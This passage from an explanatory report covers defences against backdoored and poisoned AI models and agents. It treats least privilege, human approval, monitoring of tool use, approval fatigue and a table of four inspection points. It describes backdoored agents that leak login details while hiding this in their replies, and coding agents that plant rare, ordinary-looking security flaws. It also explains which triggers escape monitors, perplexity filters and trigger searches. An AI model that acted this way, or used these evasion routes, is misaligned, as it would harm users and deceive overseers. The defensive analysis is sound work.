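This is most useful for agents that can do damage directly, like those in Hu and colleagues' experiments. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

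The oldest protection is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. An agent that summarises customer emails has to read the mailbox, but it doesn't have to send messages or contact outside websites. If the system around the agent blocks those actions, a backdoor that makes it try to upload the emails will fail, whatever triggers it. For risky actions an agent does need, such as deleting files or installing software, the system can require a person's approval.

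The check has to examine the agent's actions, not its account of them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent that behaved normally until a certain year and then leaked login details in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, without mentioning this in its replies. Monitoring its tool use could catch the leaks.

How much an imperfect monitor helps depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose it has a 95% chance of catching each of the attacker's commands, independently of the others. If the system blocks the commands it catches but lets the agent carry on, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the operator stops the agent at the first alarm, the attacker gets a command through only if the monitor misses the first one, which has a 5% chance. As with poisoned documents, though, the chances may not be independent, because the commands may be alike.

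Confirmation has a human weakness as well. Somebody who has to approve a hundred harmless commands a day will probably stop reading them.

Some harmful outputs don't require any special permission. A chatbot that speaks badly of a politician, for example, only has to write text, as it normally does. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoored coding agent that adds subtle security flaws to American software, but rarely enough that the total stays within the normal range for AI-written code. A reviewer who found one of these flaws would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. Output checks work better against actions the system should never take than against harmful actions that look like ordinary mistakes.

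### The four points of inspection compared

Defenders who look for a backdoor later need to know less about the training data, but the backdoor is closer to causing harm. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences applied after training usually require access to the model's weights and a small set of clean examples. Checks on inputs and outputs can often work without the weights.

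| Where | What the defender needs | What the check assumes | Main cost | What escapes | When the warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The data, and often a model trained on it | Poison differs measurably from clean data | An extra training run, and some clean data lost | Poison that resembles clean data in both appearance and effect | Before the final training run |
| Trained model | Usually the weights, sometimes a clean model or clean examples | The trigger is small, memorised or close to a prompt the defender tries | Hours to days of computing per model | Triggers based on style, context or an unsuspected topic | After training but before release |
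| Inputs | Access to each input, and clean examples to set a threshold | The trigger looks odd or overrides the rest of the input | Extra computing for every input | Natural-looking triggers, and triggers that work only on some inputs | When somebody uses the trigger |
| Outputs and actions | Control of the system around the model | The harm is recognisable or the action is forbidden | Delays, interruptions and lost functions | Harm that looks like an ordinary mistake | Just before the harm, or after it |

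The property that hides poisoned examples in the training data can also hide the trigger at inference. If an ordinary topic activates the backdoor, neither the training data nor the user's question contains a strange string for a perplexity filter to remove. A search through single tokens also fails to find the trigger. However, a topic is a less precise trigger, so users or testers may activate the backdoor by accident.

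Hiding a backdoor in the training data helps the attacker much less at inference if only the training examples are disguised. To use Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker has to put the patch on a picture, where a person or a program can detect it. Turner and colleagues used a faint trigger in training, but the backdoor worked better when the trigger was at full strength at inference, which makes the triggered pictures easier to notice than the poisoned training pictures. A natural-looking dataset also doesn't help a backdoored agent get past a rule against sending passwords to unknown addresses.
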